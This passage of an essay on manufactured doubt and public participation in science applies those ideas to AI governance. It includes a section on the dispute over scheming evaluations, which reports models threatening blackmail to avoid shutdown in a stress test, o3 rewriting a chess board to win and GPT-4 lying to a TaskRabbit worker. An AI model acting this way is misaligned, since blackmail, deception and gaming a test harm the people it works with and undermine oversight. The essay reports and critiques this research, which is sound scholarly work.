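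In *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017), Le Bihan and Amadi try to repair the conditions by separating what causes the harm across a wide range of circumstances from what contributes only in some, such as severe consequences and hidden agendas. The reliable causes, in their view, are skewed science and its effective spread to the public. This fits tobacco well, since a slanted study that never reached the public would not have misled it. The account also focuses on things outsiders can observe, although they still have to agree on which science is skewed.

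Boaz Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets three conditions for dissent, and breaking any one of them makes it inappropriate. One is political legitimacy, which would rule out a view that gained its influence through massive lobbying or without adequate representation of stakeholders. Another is fairness, which requires that the harm not fall unjustly on one group if the dissenters turn out to be wrong.

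Miller's last condition, on the evidential threshold, is the easiest to apply. Scientists often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Miller says 4.6% or 6% would have served just as well, but 45% would not, because it would let through results barely better than chance. A threshold also must not make an unwelcome result nearly impossible. In one experiment on genetically modified corn, almost all the ladybirds that ate it had died after eight days. In the next experiment, an industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for them.

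Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, thinks criteria like Miller's can identify egregious cases but will leave many others in dispute. For example, some people see industry influence behind the claim that ordinary exposure to bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, is harmless, while others think the scientific disagreement is real. The fairness and legitimacy conditions would also be hard to apply in a forum on AI, because Larkfield and the hospital would disagree about what is fair. A forum that used fairness to decide whom to hear would first have to settle much of the dispute it was set up to resolve.

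### When people misuse the label

During the Covid-19 pandemic, commentators called scientists "merchants of doubt" for questioning lockdowns, school closures and particular treatments. Gavin Yamey and David Gorski did so in a 2021 *British Medical Journal* opinion essay that compared dissenting scientists to people who deny global warming. A later correction withdrew some of the essay's factual allegations.

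Critics object that the comparison with tobacco assumes that an industry gains from the doubt and that there is a body of knowledge to obscure. Dissenters on Covid held such varied views that no single industry would have gained from all of them, and the virus was too new for a consensus on many questions. Some arguments, like those over closing schools, were also partly about values. Elliott reports a related complaint that journalists covering the origin of the virus were so keen to present a consensus that they missed its weaknesses. They had probably become cautious partly because people had criticised them for giving climate deniers too much space.

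Plenty of what people said about Covid was false, so this does not vindicate everyone who dissented. People can also manufacture doubt about a new subject. The cigarette makers met only three years after *JAMA* published a landmark article linking smoking to lung cancer. But the critics are right that anyone who calls dissent manufactured doubt should be able to say who gains from it and which established finding it obscures.

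Like tobacco, AI has a rich industry with much to lose from regulation, but as with Covid, there is little settled knowledge. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) nevertheless calls people who reject any concern about AI risk "AI Risk Deniers" and compares the effects of their views to those of climate denial. It also quotes a description of sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". By Miller's criteria, that consensus is weak support. A consensus probably reflects knowledge if its members mean the same things by their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence, and come from varied backgrounds and political camps. Many people join the AI safety community because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had joined for other reasons.

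### The dispute over scheming evaluations

The criteria are hard to apply to real disputes, such as the one over scheming evaluations, which test whether AI models covertly pursue aims of their own. Researchers usually put a model in an invented scenario and watch what it does. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models had access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some of the models threatened to reveal the affair.

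In July 2025, twelve researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), which made four complaints about research on AI scheming. The paper compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, in which researchers collected charming anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to them, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model. Studies also often lack hypotheses and control conditions. One paper reported that models hacked a chess game to win, and its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite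 the board in 74% of games.)

The theory behind the tests is also often unclear. A model that wavers between conflicting instructions sounds sinister if one of them is to shut itself down, but nobody would worry about the same behavior if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend. Finally, researchers overinterpret their results and describe models as though they had human intentions, as in one paper that used the word "pretending" 137 times.

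Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported much the same criticisms from other people. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, said AI evaluation was in disarray. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, complained of cherry-picked results. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI czar and an opponent of much AI regulation, said the evaluations used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines".

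Researchers who run such tests replied that the complaints do not apply to all of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that the critique lumped Redwood's work in with the rest, although the institute had credited a paper he led with having a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, agreed that machine learning researchers need better training in experimental design, but thought AI changes too fast for researchers to do without quick exploratory work. Summerfield and colleagues had acknowledged that some of the research was good, and they wanted more rigorous tests because they took the risk seriously.

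Under Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, the institute's critique does not count as harmful. Wrongly dismissing scheming could have severe consequences, and the companies and the public bear different risks. But the institute asks researchers to follow conventional standards, such as using controls, and does not ask anyone to put companies' interests first. Sacks's version is harder to classify. If Sacks wanted governments to ignore scheming until the tests improve, that would protect companies to the public's detriment. Even then, Sacks's criticism would meet the conditions only if it also violated scientific standards, and its points about method were largely the same as the institute's.

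The condition about standards is weak here because the field has few standards to violate. Harry Mayne of Oxford and colleagues there and at the institute reviewed 445 AI evaluations on many subjects. They found that papers often fail to define their concepts and claim more than their evidence supports. If that is normal, poor methods do not distinguish a doubt campaign from ordinary research.

Miller's condition on thresholds is more useful. Summerfield and colleagues point out that today's models do nothing until someone gives them an input, so no experiment could satisfy a critic who would accept only scheming that nobody had prompted in any way. If the critic instead asks for the same scenario with a harmless cover story, researchers could run that experiment next week.

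Researchers responded to the criticism. Transformer reported that the institute's own team was stating hypotheses before running experiments, and separating what models can do from what they tend to do. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepted that artificial scenarios are a poor guide to ordinary use and looked for incidents among real users instead. It also noted that some of the criticism came from people who had run such experiments. The criticism improved the research, whatever Sacks hoped to gain from it.

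### Whether motive matters

A critic's motive does not affect the worth of a criticism that anyone can check, such as the claim that a study had no control condition. Judging a criticism by its motive can also mislead. Herbert Terrace, the psychologist whose analysis led to the collapse of ape-language research, had hoped that his own chimpanzee would learn language.

A reporter's motive matters more when nobody can check the report. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron has a certain flaw, and someone reports having found it but won't share the details. An independent tester might report the flaw 90% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The tester's report would then be 18 times as likely if the flaw exists, so the hospital should raise its estimate to about 82%. A rival might report the flaw 95% of the time if it were real and 80% of the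 time if it were not, so the hospital should raise its estimate only to about 23%. If the rival shares the requests it used so that the hospital can reproduce the flaw, the hospital no longer needs to consider who found it.

Motive also affects which facts people mention. A rival may accurately report every flaw in Heron but leave out every test it passed, which is called selective sharing. Motive affects the conclusions people draw, too. Sacks and the institute agreed that many scheming tests were weak, but Sacks also suggested that researchers had effectively designed them for publicity, a claim about intent that criticism of method cannot establish.

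A forum can learn something about critics' motives by asking them in advance what result would satisfy them. Ruth would ask for 1,500 clean trials and agree to the launch if she got them. Someone who wants delay will tend to raise a new objection even after getting the result they asked for. But an honest critic may also raise a new objection, as Ruth might if she learned during the trials that the mock hospital was much better defended than real ones. The forum therefore has reason to ask for an explanation when a critic's demand changes.

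### Whether AI companies follow the tobacco pattern

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the best-known comparison between the AI industry and earlier ones that manufactured doubt. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and warns that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can serve the same purpose. Its main argument is that if governments wait for strong evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, companies have the incentive and the ability to keep that evidence from appearing.

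To show the resemblance, they print three unattributed quotations asking for more certainty before action and invite readers to guess the sources. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about a California AI bill. They sound alike, but anyone who sincerely thought the evidence was thin would say something similar, so the resemblance is weak evidence of an intent to manufacture doubt.

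Casper and colleagues also examine a 2024 article by seventeen authors that called for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" AI policy. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Readers should have known about these ties, but a conflict of interest does not show that someone is insincere. The article also favoured more evaluation, red-teaming and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Favouring these measures does not prove sincerity either, since the cigarette makers asked for more research too. A better test would be whether the authors would support a law giving outsiders access to the evidence. Casper and colleagues warn against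 treating everyone who wants evidence-based policy as one camp.

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that technology companies are already manipulating research. Some of their evidence comes from internal documents, mostly about Meta's social media and virtual-reality products. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They also said that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. On AI itself, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.

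They also compare the statistical thresholds in different studies of Meta's platforms. Researchers at Meta counted a benefit to well-being as significant if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. Work with outside academics on possible harms to the 2020 election used a stricter method, which corrects for the fact that testing many outcomes will turn up some effects by luck. One of these studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The probability of getting such a result by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. It would have counted under the 10% threshold used for benefits. Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the comparison does not show bad faith, but it does show that holding harms to a higher standard than benefits can make a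 company look better than it should, even when each study is defensible.

Companies can also get helpful research from honest scientists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how an industry can fund scientists whose methods already tend to favour it, without interfering in their work. These scientists publish more and win promotion, and their sincere disagreement with colleagues can convince regulators that a question is still open.

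None of this amounts to the proof that the courts had against the tobacco companies. No documents have surfaced in which AI executives accept that a model is dangerous and plan to make the public doubt it. Their absence is weak evidence, because companies have sold chatbots for only about four years and the tobacco papers took decades to appear. Better evidence against a tobacco-style campaign is that AI companies do not keep a united front. The cigarette makers agreed in 1953 that none of them would advertise its product as less risky than the others. Anthropic, by contrast, published a study in which its own model attempted blackmail, and a competitor's employee criticised that kind of research.

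AI companies may also benefit more from false confidence than from doubt. De Melo-Martín points out that industries can manufacture agreement as well as dissent. In the 1990s, American medical bodies began to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", out of reasonable concern that doctors were undertreating it. At the same time, drug companies promoted long-term opioid use, played down addiction and influenced clinical guidelines. Before 1 March, Larkfield needs people to agree that Heron is safe. It would gain from doubt only later, if a regulator proposed to restrict Heron. Criteria that look for harmful dissent would miss any manufactured agreement before then.

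### Manufactured alarm

People also accuse AI companies and campaigners of exaggerating danger. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay about AI far more capable than people, argues that stories about such systems do "very intentional political work" and draw governments' attention towards speculative future harms. Companies and campaigners may have motives to exaggerate, since frightening results attract funding and press coverage, and a large company might welcome rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. But this charge needs the same kind of proof as the charge of manufactured doubt, in this case evidence that people privately thought the danger was small while telling the public it was large.

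The blackmail study is the best test case because its lead author, Aengus Lynch, spoke openly about its purpose. Lynch told Transformer that the team wanted to educate people about the risks and to make "a demo which is as shockingly harmful as possible". When the model found a harmless alternative to blackmail, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers changed the scenario to remove it. Lynch added that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

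This design has the same defect as the ladybird experiment when used to estimate how often models would blackmail people, but the bias runs in the other direction. The researchers kept adjusting the conditions until the result they were looking for became likely. The design is still sound evidence that a model can do such a thing under pressure, since one real example is enough. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said that they had explained at the front of their discussion that this was a stress test, and that they were not necessarily to blame when others misread it. Most news coverage did not mention that it was a stress test.

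So the public may well have come away with an exaggerated idea of the danger, but the researchers' statements do not suggest that they secretly believed it was small. Summerfield and colleagues think that most safety researchers are sincerely worried, and that this worry can lead them to overinterpret results. Mayne told Transformer that people in AI safety often talk about using scary demonstrations to persuade policymakers and win funding. Mayne considers this a valid tactic, as long as nobody confuses the demonstrations with scientific measurement.

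## The case for open participation, and its critics

Sincere researchers can all make the same mistake, which is what the AI Security Institute's team suspected of people who study scheming. The case for letting outsiders in starts from that possibility. Philosophers and sociologists built it mostly on disputes about medicine, pollution and radiation, and it has five premises:

1. Experts who share a training, an employer or a set of assumptions also share blind spots.
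2. People outside the group know things the experts don't, or start from different assumptions.
3. An open forum makes the experts answer those people.
4. Conclusions that have survived answered criticism are better justified.
5. People accept decisions in which they had a fair say.

Therefore, participation helps disputes end with the right answer, and helps them stay ended.

The first four premises support the claim that participation leads to right answers, and the fifth supports the claim that disputes then stay settled. One claim can therefore be false even if the other is true. For example, a panel could hear and satisfy everyone but still approve a dangerous system.

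### A shared assumption about soil

The best-known evidence comes from hill sheep farms in Cumbria, north-west England. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium on upland Britain. Government scientists said at first that the fallout would have no effects. On 20 June the agriculture ministry suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, and in July it extended the ban indefinitely. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) uses long interviews with the farmers to explain why they stopped believing the scientists.

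Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, gives the reasoning behind the three weeks. Lambs excrete caesium quickly enough to halve its concentration about every 12 days. The ministry had found 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. If a lamb took in no more caesium, its level would fall from 1,500 to 1,000 in about a week and to roughly 450 in three weeks, so three weeks looked cautious.

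But the lambs kept taking in caesium. The scientists had based their model on research on clay soils, which bind caesium so that it cannot get into new grass. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil into the grass and back into the sheep year after year.

Kurtulmuş's *The Democratization of Science* summarises the philosopher Helen Longino's general account of how such mistakes survive. A fact is evidence for a hypothesis only if you hold certain background beliefs. The speed at which lambs excrete caesium is evidence that a short ban is enough only if you believe the soil will trap the rest. If everyone in a group holds the same background belief, nobody has much reason to state it, let alone test it.

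One could reply that specialists are the least likely to be complacent. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, describe the "core set" in a scientific controversy, often no more than a dozen people who do the experiments or the theory. Its members constantly hear one another's counter-arguments and are slow to become certain, while scientists further away read condensed accounts and become certain sooner. If that is right, outsiders may be more overconfident than the experts they want to correct.

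This reply works well for a field with several rival laboratories. Larkfield's safety staff have one employer and one launch date, so they are less likely to hear the arguments that keep a core set cautious. The reply also leaves room for specialists from neighbouring fields, who may have mattered most in Cumbria. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had warned the government the caesium would persist, but that the official advisers, who thought in terms of physics, ignored them. This is weak evidence, because people often remember having been right when they weren't. If the ecologists' account is true, though, the ministry could have corrected its model by listening to them, without consulting farmers.

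### What the farmers knew

The farmers could have corrected practical mistakes. To test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep it out of the sheep, scientists spread different amounts on different plots and fenced sheep inside. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway, then quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also told farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. One farmer explained that valley grass is so scarce the sheep would have stripped it bare in days.

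Wynne treats the farmers as laypeople with valuable knowledge. Collins and Evans object that people with long experience of raising sheep on those hills, close to a nuclear plant, are experts without certificates. They call "lay expertise" an oxymoron. On their reading, the scientists should have listened to a small group of specialists, and the case does not support consulting the public at large on technical matters.

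Collins and Evans think that sociologists were right to attack certified elites for deciding in secret, but that the attack left no principled limit on who should take part in technical judgements. They call this the Problem of Extension. They base their own limit on what a person can do. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a field, and people with interactional expertise know enough to hold a useful conversation with those who do. Everyone else, including scientists outside their own specialism, has a citizen's say in the politics but no special say in the technical argument. The hospital's head of computer security would therefore join the technical argument about Heron, but a Nobel Prize-winning chemist would not.

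They also have advice for experts whom nobody will listen to. Two groups can combine what they know if only one learns the other's language, and in Cumbria the scientists should have learned the farmers'. Failing that, someone who understood both sides, such as a Greenpeace scientist, could have represented the farmers.

Collins and Evans admit that this limit has a gap. A forum has to decide which fields are relevant before it can ask who is an expert in them, and they offer almost no guidance on that beyond preferring astronomy to astrology. People often disagree about which fields are relevant to AI. The AI Security Institute's critique of scheming research drew on the history of teaching apes to sign, and a forum that admitted only machine learning specialists might never have heard it.

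Ordinary knowledge can matter too. In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) describe their research in Togo, where the government had used machine learning and mobile-phone records to choose who would receive cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent, and whether someone could identify people from their records, while people in rural villages worried about what their spouses, households and neighbours might learn.

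The researchers nearly missed this. In the first interviews, they asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. The villagers had a lot to say once the researchers explained the data with pictures and stories, and asked how they would feel if a spouse, the village or the government saw theirs. Collins and Evans reserve the word "expertise" for specialist skills, and knowing what happens when a neighbour learns your business would hardly count as one. Yet the specialists had left this harm off their list. The second premise therefore covers more people when the question is what could go wrong in their lives than when it is whether a measurement is sound.

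### Making the experts answer

Outsiders' knowledge cannot improve a decision if the experts ignore it, as they ignored the warning about fences. In a 2002 book, Longino set out four conditions that a community must meet for criticism to work. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong quote them at length in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*. The community needs publicly recognised venues where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. It needs uptake, so that its beliefs and procedures change over time in response to critics. Critics and defenders need shared public standards for judging whether a criticism is relevant, though the standards are also open to criticism. Finally, members need what Longino calls tempered equality of intellectual authority. An argument should win because people freely accept the reasoning, whatever the wealth or power of the person making it.

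Under tempered equality, some views deserve more attention than others, because the purpose of an inquiry determines which views are relevant to it. Larkfield's ten-day review does fairly well on standards, since both sides accept the figure of 9 in 40. It does badly on equality, because Larkfield chose the testers, can decline to invite them again, and decides alone what to do about their finding.

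Longino presents these conditions as ideals, and studies of ordinary political discussion suggest how far people fall short of them. According to King and colleagues, groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme as they talk, and people who encounter a wide range of political views tend to take less part in politics. There is also modest evidence that hearing the other side's arguments has little effect on people's beliefs. Most political arguments can't be settled by a test, so these studies are a poor guide to a review like Larkfield's, though a better one to a public meeting about it.

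The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes that scientists tutor a representative sample of citizens, who would then deliberate about how society should govern and use science, giving one another's wishes the same weight as their own. He fears that without this preparation, citizens would favour short-term benefits and a few fashionable topics.

Kurtulmuş answers the worry about competence with cases in which citizens learned what they needed. AIDS patients and activists improved research on the disease. Residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, discovered a cluster of leukaemia cases and traced its cause. Parents of children with spinal muscular atrophy collected clinical data and set up a research institute. Kurtulmuş grants that these cases are exceptional. The people in them had overwhelming reasons to learn the science, unlike someone picked by lot for a few weekends. But the cases do show that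 a forum shouldn't take a lack of credentials as proof of incompetence.

When a panel is tutored, whoever writes the briefing papers and chooses the witnesses can steer the result. King and colleagues worry that this much control over information undermines the inclusiveness that made people want such panels. For a panel on Heron, most of the information would have to come from Larkfield.

### Whether Longino's norms exclude bad faith

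Kurtulmuş also worries about abuse. Many patient groups take money from industry without disclosing it, and companies have set up organisations that pretend to be grassroots movements. He replies that people will hide behind any ideal the public respects, so abuse is a reason to design participation carefully rather than give it up. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it leaves the organisers of a forum without a way to recognise Larkfield's rival or respond to it.

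Longino's norms might seem to do this already. Longino uses them to explain why creationism does not count as scientific knowledge. On this account, creationists have commitments they won't open to criticism, so they don't take part in the exchange that produces knowledge. King and colleagues agree that creationists usually forfeit their claim to scientific knowledge, but add that the failure can be subtle, because some creationists take up criticism selectively, for show, while protecting their core beliefs.

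Larkfield's rival could do the same with more skill. It could ask for a test of the monitoring, thank the testers for the result, concede the point, and then ask about something else. It would have responded every time. Longino also assigns the duty of uptake to the community, which must change its beliefs over time, and a community can do that while some of its members never change theirs. She sets no deadline for this change, which helps anyone who wants delay. Collins and Evans point out that politicians have to make decisions before scientists reach a consensus, because politics moves faster than science.

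Someone would also have to enforce the norm, and it should not be the experts under criticism. In 1986, that would have let the ministry's scientists rule on whether the farmers were listening to reason. At Larkfield, the company could dismiss its own testers as unresponsive. An independent chair would be better, but would need some standard to apply.

*Expertise in Political Contexts* (Caudill, 2020) describes a test, proposed by the sociologist Martin Weinel, for distinguishing genuine scientific controversies from counterfeit ones. Weinel studied South Africa's delay in providing AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. Thabo Mbeki's government justified the delay by pointing to a scientific controversy over the drug's safety, which Weinel argues was counterfeit. His test has four criteria for a genuine controversy, none of which requires judging anyone's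 motives. The claims must belong to the domain of science, the people making them must have relevant expertise, the experts must still disagree among themselves, and somebody must have done scientific work to support the challenge.

The Cumbrian farmers show how the criteria can go wrong. Many of them privately suspected that some of the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear plant where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. For at least a year, government scientists almost unanimously blamed Chernobyl, citing the ratio between two forms of caesium, which is about two to one in fresh fallout and ten to one in the older material from Sellafield. Because the scientists agreed, a chair who applied Weinel's third criterion would probably have ruled the controversy counterfeit. Wynne reports that only about half of the caesium later turned out to be from Chernobyl, and that the rest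 came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers who thought that none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong too, but the question deserved a hearing. The criterion would have worked better if the chair had counted the farmers as experts, but whether they were experts was itself in dispute.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went much further than Longino, claiming that a free society should give scientific experts no special authority, a claim Brown examines in *Against Expertise*. Feyerabend saw disagreement as a sign that a critical community is flourishing. *Feyerabend and manufactured disagreement* (2020) assesses this view in light of campaigns like the tobacco industry's. Such campaigns are a serious problem for his view, because if a company can buy disagreement, the amount of disagreement is weak evidence of a community's health.

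Feyerabend did distinguish a crank, who refuses to take criticism seriously, from a respectable thinker, who may hold the same opinion but considers the objections to it. This test is close to Longino's uptake and needs a referee just as much, but it usefully separates the opinion from the person. If a forum thinks the rival's latest objection might be good, it can ask a tester with nothing to gain to take it over. The chair can also declare an objection answered without ruling on why anyone raised it. So Longino's norms describe what is wrong with the bad-faith participant, but they won't keep that participant out unless someone independent has the power to close an objection.

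### Arguing about the wrong thing

Answering critics improves a conclusion only if the answer addresses what they disagree with. King and colleagues think forums often fail to do this, a problem they call misidentified dissent. Organisers divide people into supporters and opponents of a proposal before finding out why they hold those views.

People may disagree about a fact, have conflicting interests, or hold worldviews so different that they can't agree on what counts as evidence. King and colleagues are most interested in what they call unsettled dissent, in which people accept the same rules of evidence and argue sincerely but still draw different conclusions. This is the kind of disagreement that discussion can help with, but they fear forums will mistake it for a hopeless clash of worldviews.

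People can also make the opposite mistake and argue about facts when they disagree about something else. In 2011 Quebec's National Assembly voted to ban the kirpan, a ceremonial dagger that some Sikhs wear, from its building. The official reason was security. Sikhs answered that the kirpan is a religious symbol and not a weapon, and none of them argued that religion should outrank security. But Quebec also promoted the ban as a stand for secularism. If secularism was the real reason, evidence about the danger of kirpans would not have changed the result.

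King and colleagues suggest recording separately whether people support a proposal and whether they share the reason for it. For example, if the proposal is to delay Heron until someone has tested the monitoring, because a break-in could close a hospital, evaluators would record support for the delay separately from concern about a break-in.

| Who | Supports the delay? | Shares the reason? | Term in King and colleagues |
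|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital, which fears a break-in | Yes | Yes | Full assent |
| Larkfield's rival, which wants time to sell its own assistant | Yes | No | Attenuated assent |
| A clinic, which fears break-ins but needs Heron now to repair its old software | No | Yes | Attenuated dissent |
| A programmer who thinks the danger is imaginary | No | No | Full dissent |

A simple count would group the hospital with the rival and the clinic with the programmer. More tests of Heron might persuade the programmer, but they wouldn't help the clinic, which might be satisfied with early access for vetted customers. The scheme assumes that each proposal has one overriding reason, which is rarely true. It also relies on people to give their reasons honestly, but Larkfield's rival will say it is worried about the hospital.

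### Experts and equals

Sorting disagreements doesn't settle whose judgement should count. The social theorist Stephen Turner has written about the conflict between expertise and democratic equality. Citizens are supposed to discuss public questions as equals, but they often have to defer to experts whose claims they can't check.

Collins and Evans explain that Turner distinguishes five kinds of expert by how they came to be accepted. Physicists have authority throughout society because nearly everyone believes that physics works. Theologians have authority among believers, and some new kinds of therapist attract their own followers. The last two kinds owe their audience to organisations, such as professional agencies that promote them or government departments that use their advice. Professional AI evaluators arguably belong with these last two, because companies and government institutes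 use their work but the public has had little chance to see whether their judgements turn out to be right. They therefore have a weaker claim to public trust than physicists do.

As Caudill explains, Collins and Evans respond by dividing a decision into two phases. In the technical phase, experts with or without formal credentials work out what is true. In the political phase, all citizens have an equal stake, and their representatives may reject the experts' advice as long as they do so openly and don't misrepresent it.

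The evidential threshold doesn't belong clearly to either phase. Caudill notes that observation and theory can't determine how much evidence of a risk should be enough for a government to act. In Kurtulmuş's example, the public wants to close a factory if its chemicals are harmful, and asks scientists whether they are. If the scientists demand extremely strong evidence before saying yes, the factory will probably stay open, and they will have used a political power that nobody gave them, perhaps without noticing. Ruth and Imran could largely avoid this by reporting *p*, the chance of serious harm, and letting the public or its representatives set the threshold.

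### Fair hearings and lasting decisions

The later history of the Cumbrian farms is a good test of the fifth premise. Farmers helped the monitoring teams measure their sheep and talked through the readings with them, and Nisbet reports that this restored some of the farmers' dignity. They came to trust scientists from a local research institute, who lived in the area and were open about what they didn't know, but they never came to trust the central ministry.

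The restrictions lasted 26 years. In 1997, experts from Britain's radiological protection board discussed alternatives with farmers, unions, park authorities and others. One idea was to give the sheep Prussian Blue, a compound that stops the gut absorbing caesium. The farmers or other groups rejected many of the options because of their cost, the damage to protected land, or the harm to the lamb's reputation as organic. Over the first twenty years, participants overwhelmingly favoured keeping things as they were. They had honest reasons to prefer an arrangement they knew and don't seem to have been stalling, but an open process let each group object to every alternative.

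A change of standard ended the deadlock. In 2007 and 2009 the International Commission on Radiological Protection published guidance that favoured judging the dose a person receives over applying a fixed limit to the meat. New surveys estimated that the most exposed people would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level of 1. Officials held a workshop with farmers and the meat industry, then a twelve-week public consultation that drew 15 responses, most of them supportive. The government's food agency lifted the last restrictions in June 2012 and received no complaints from consumers.

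Participation probably helped people accept that decision, but new measurements and a different threshold made it possible. Nisbet gives participation more credit. However, Nisbet co-wrote the report on the 1997 discussions and is affiliated with the commission that issued the guidance, so Nisbet is partly describing their own work.

Silence is also easy to mistake for acceptance. Wynne found that farmers who doubted the scientists in private refused to say so to journalists, because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield and because they expected the experts to belittle them. "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas," one said. An official at a quiet public meeting would have learned little about what the farmers believed.

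A fair hearing also cannot make up for being wrong. Wynne reports that the farmers judged scientists partly by whether their predictions came true, whether they accepted criticism, and whom they worked for. The scientists' predictions failed repeatedly. If Larkfield held an exemplary hearing and Heron then broke into a hospital, few people would still accept the decision just because the hearing had been fair. The fifth premise therefore depends on the fourth more than the argument suggests.

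Most people will never attend a hearing. Kurtulmuş suggests that small panels of citizens can act as trusted proxies for everyone else. This could work, but people who had no say would be expected to accept a decision because others like them took part.

### Which questions to open, and to whom

Organisers should invite the widest range of participants at the start, while they are still deciding what the question is and which kinds of expertise bear on it. Mistakes made then are hard to undo, and a short open call is an easy way to find out, for example, that the ministry is wrong about the soil or that villagers fear their neighbours more than the government.

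Factual questions, such as whether Larkfield's monitoring catches split requests, should be open to anyone who can help answer them, with or without credentials. The rival can take part too, because an attack that others can reproduce is equally good evidence whoever found it. Larkfield can limit the dangerous details to a small group of vetted testers, as long as it doesn't choose all of them. The argument doesn't justify asking the general public whether the mock hospital was a realistic target.

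The people who would use Heron or live with its failures should help list the possible harms. A nurse may know which system a ward can't do without for an hour, and a patient may worry about something that no security specialist has considered. Organisers should ask them about their work and lives, not about attack rates.

Citizens should decide, as equals, how much risk is acceptable and how much evidence is enough. Their elected representatives could decide for them, or a panel of the kind Kitcher proposes could advise. Experts would estimate *p*. Larkfield, its rival, the clinic and the hospital would testify about what they stand to gain or lose, but none of them should set the threshold for everyone else.

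## How true but selected evidence can mislead an open forum

An interested party can mislead a forum by choosing which results to share, even if others can reproduce every result it shares. This selection is hard to object to because everything the party shares is true.

Cigarette makers often publicised research selectively. In 1954 they sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The history doesn't show how much difference this selection made, because smoking was already part of everyday life and the industry also gave money to politicians. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner therefore built a computer model to study the effect of selection on its own in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

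### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

The scientists in the model compare two options, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B is slightly better and works with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is small. But the scientists don't know whether B's probability is 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, which would make it slightly worse than A.

Each scientist starts with a random credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B *n* times. The others use A and learn nothing new from it. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates their credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A run ends when all the scientists are more than 99% sure that B is better, or when none of them tries B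 any more.

Policy makers run no tests of their own. They begin with credences below 0.5 and hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends every policy maker only those in which B failed more often than it worked. The propagandist never alters a result or tries to influence the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation a thousand times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs where the scientists reached the right answer. Without a propagandist, the policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists. With one, the policy makers often became nearly certain that A was better while the scientists were nearly certain of the opposite.

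### One round, worked through

The reason is easiest to see with odds. A credence of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Write *p* for 0.5 + ε. Each success is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if B is better than if it is worse, and each failure is less likely by the same factor. A success and a failure therefore cancel out, and only the surplus of successes over failures matters. With *k* successes in *n* trials, that surplus is 2*k* − *n*. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

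new log-odds = old log-odds + (2*k* − *n*) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

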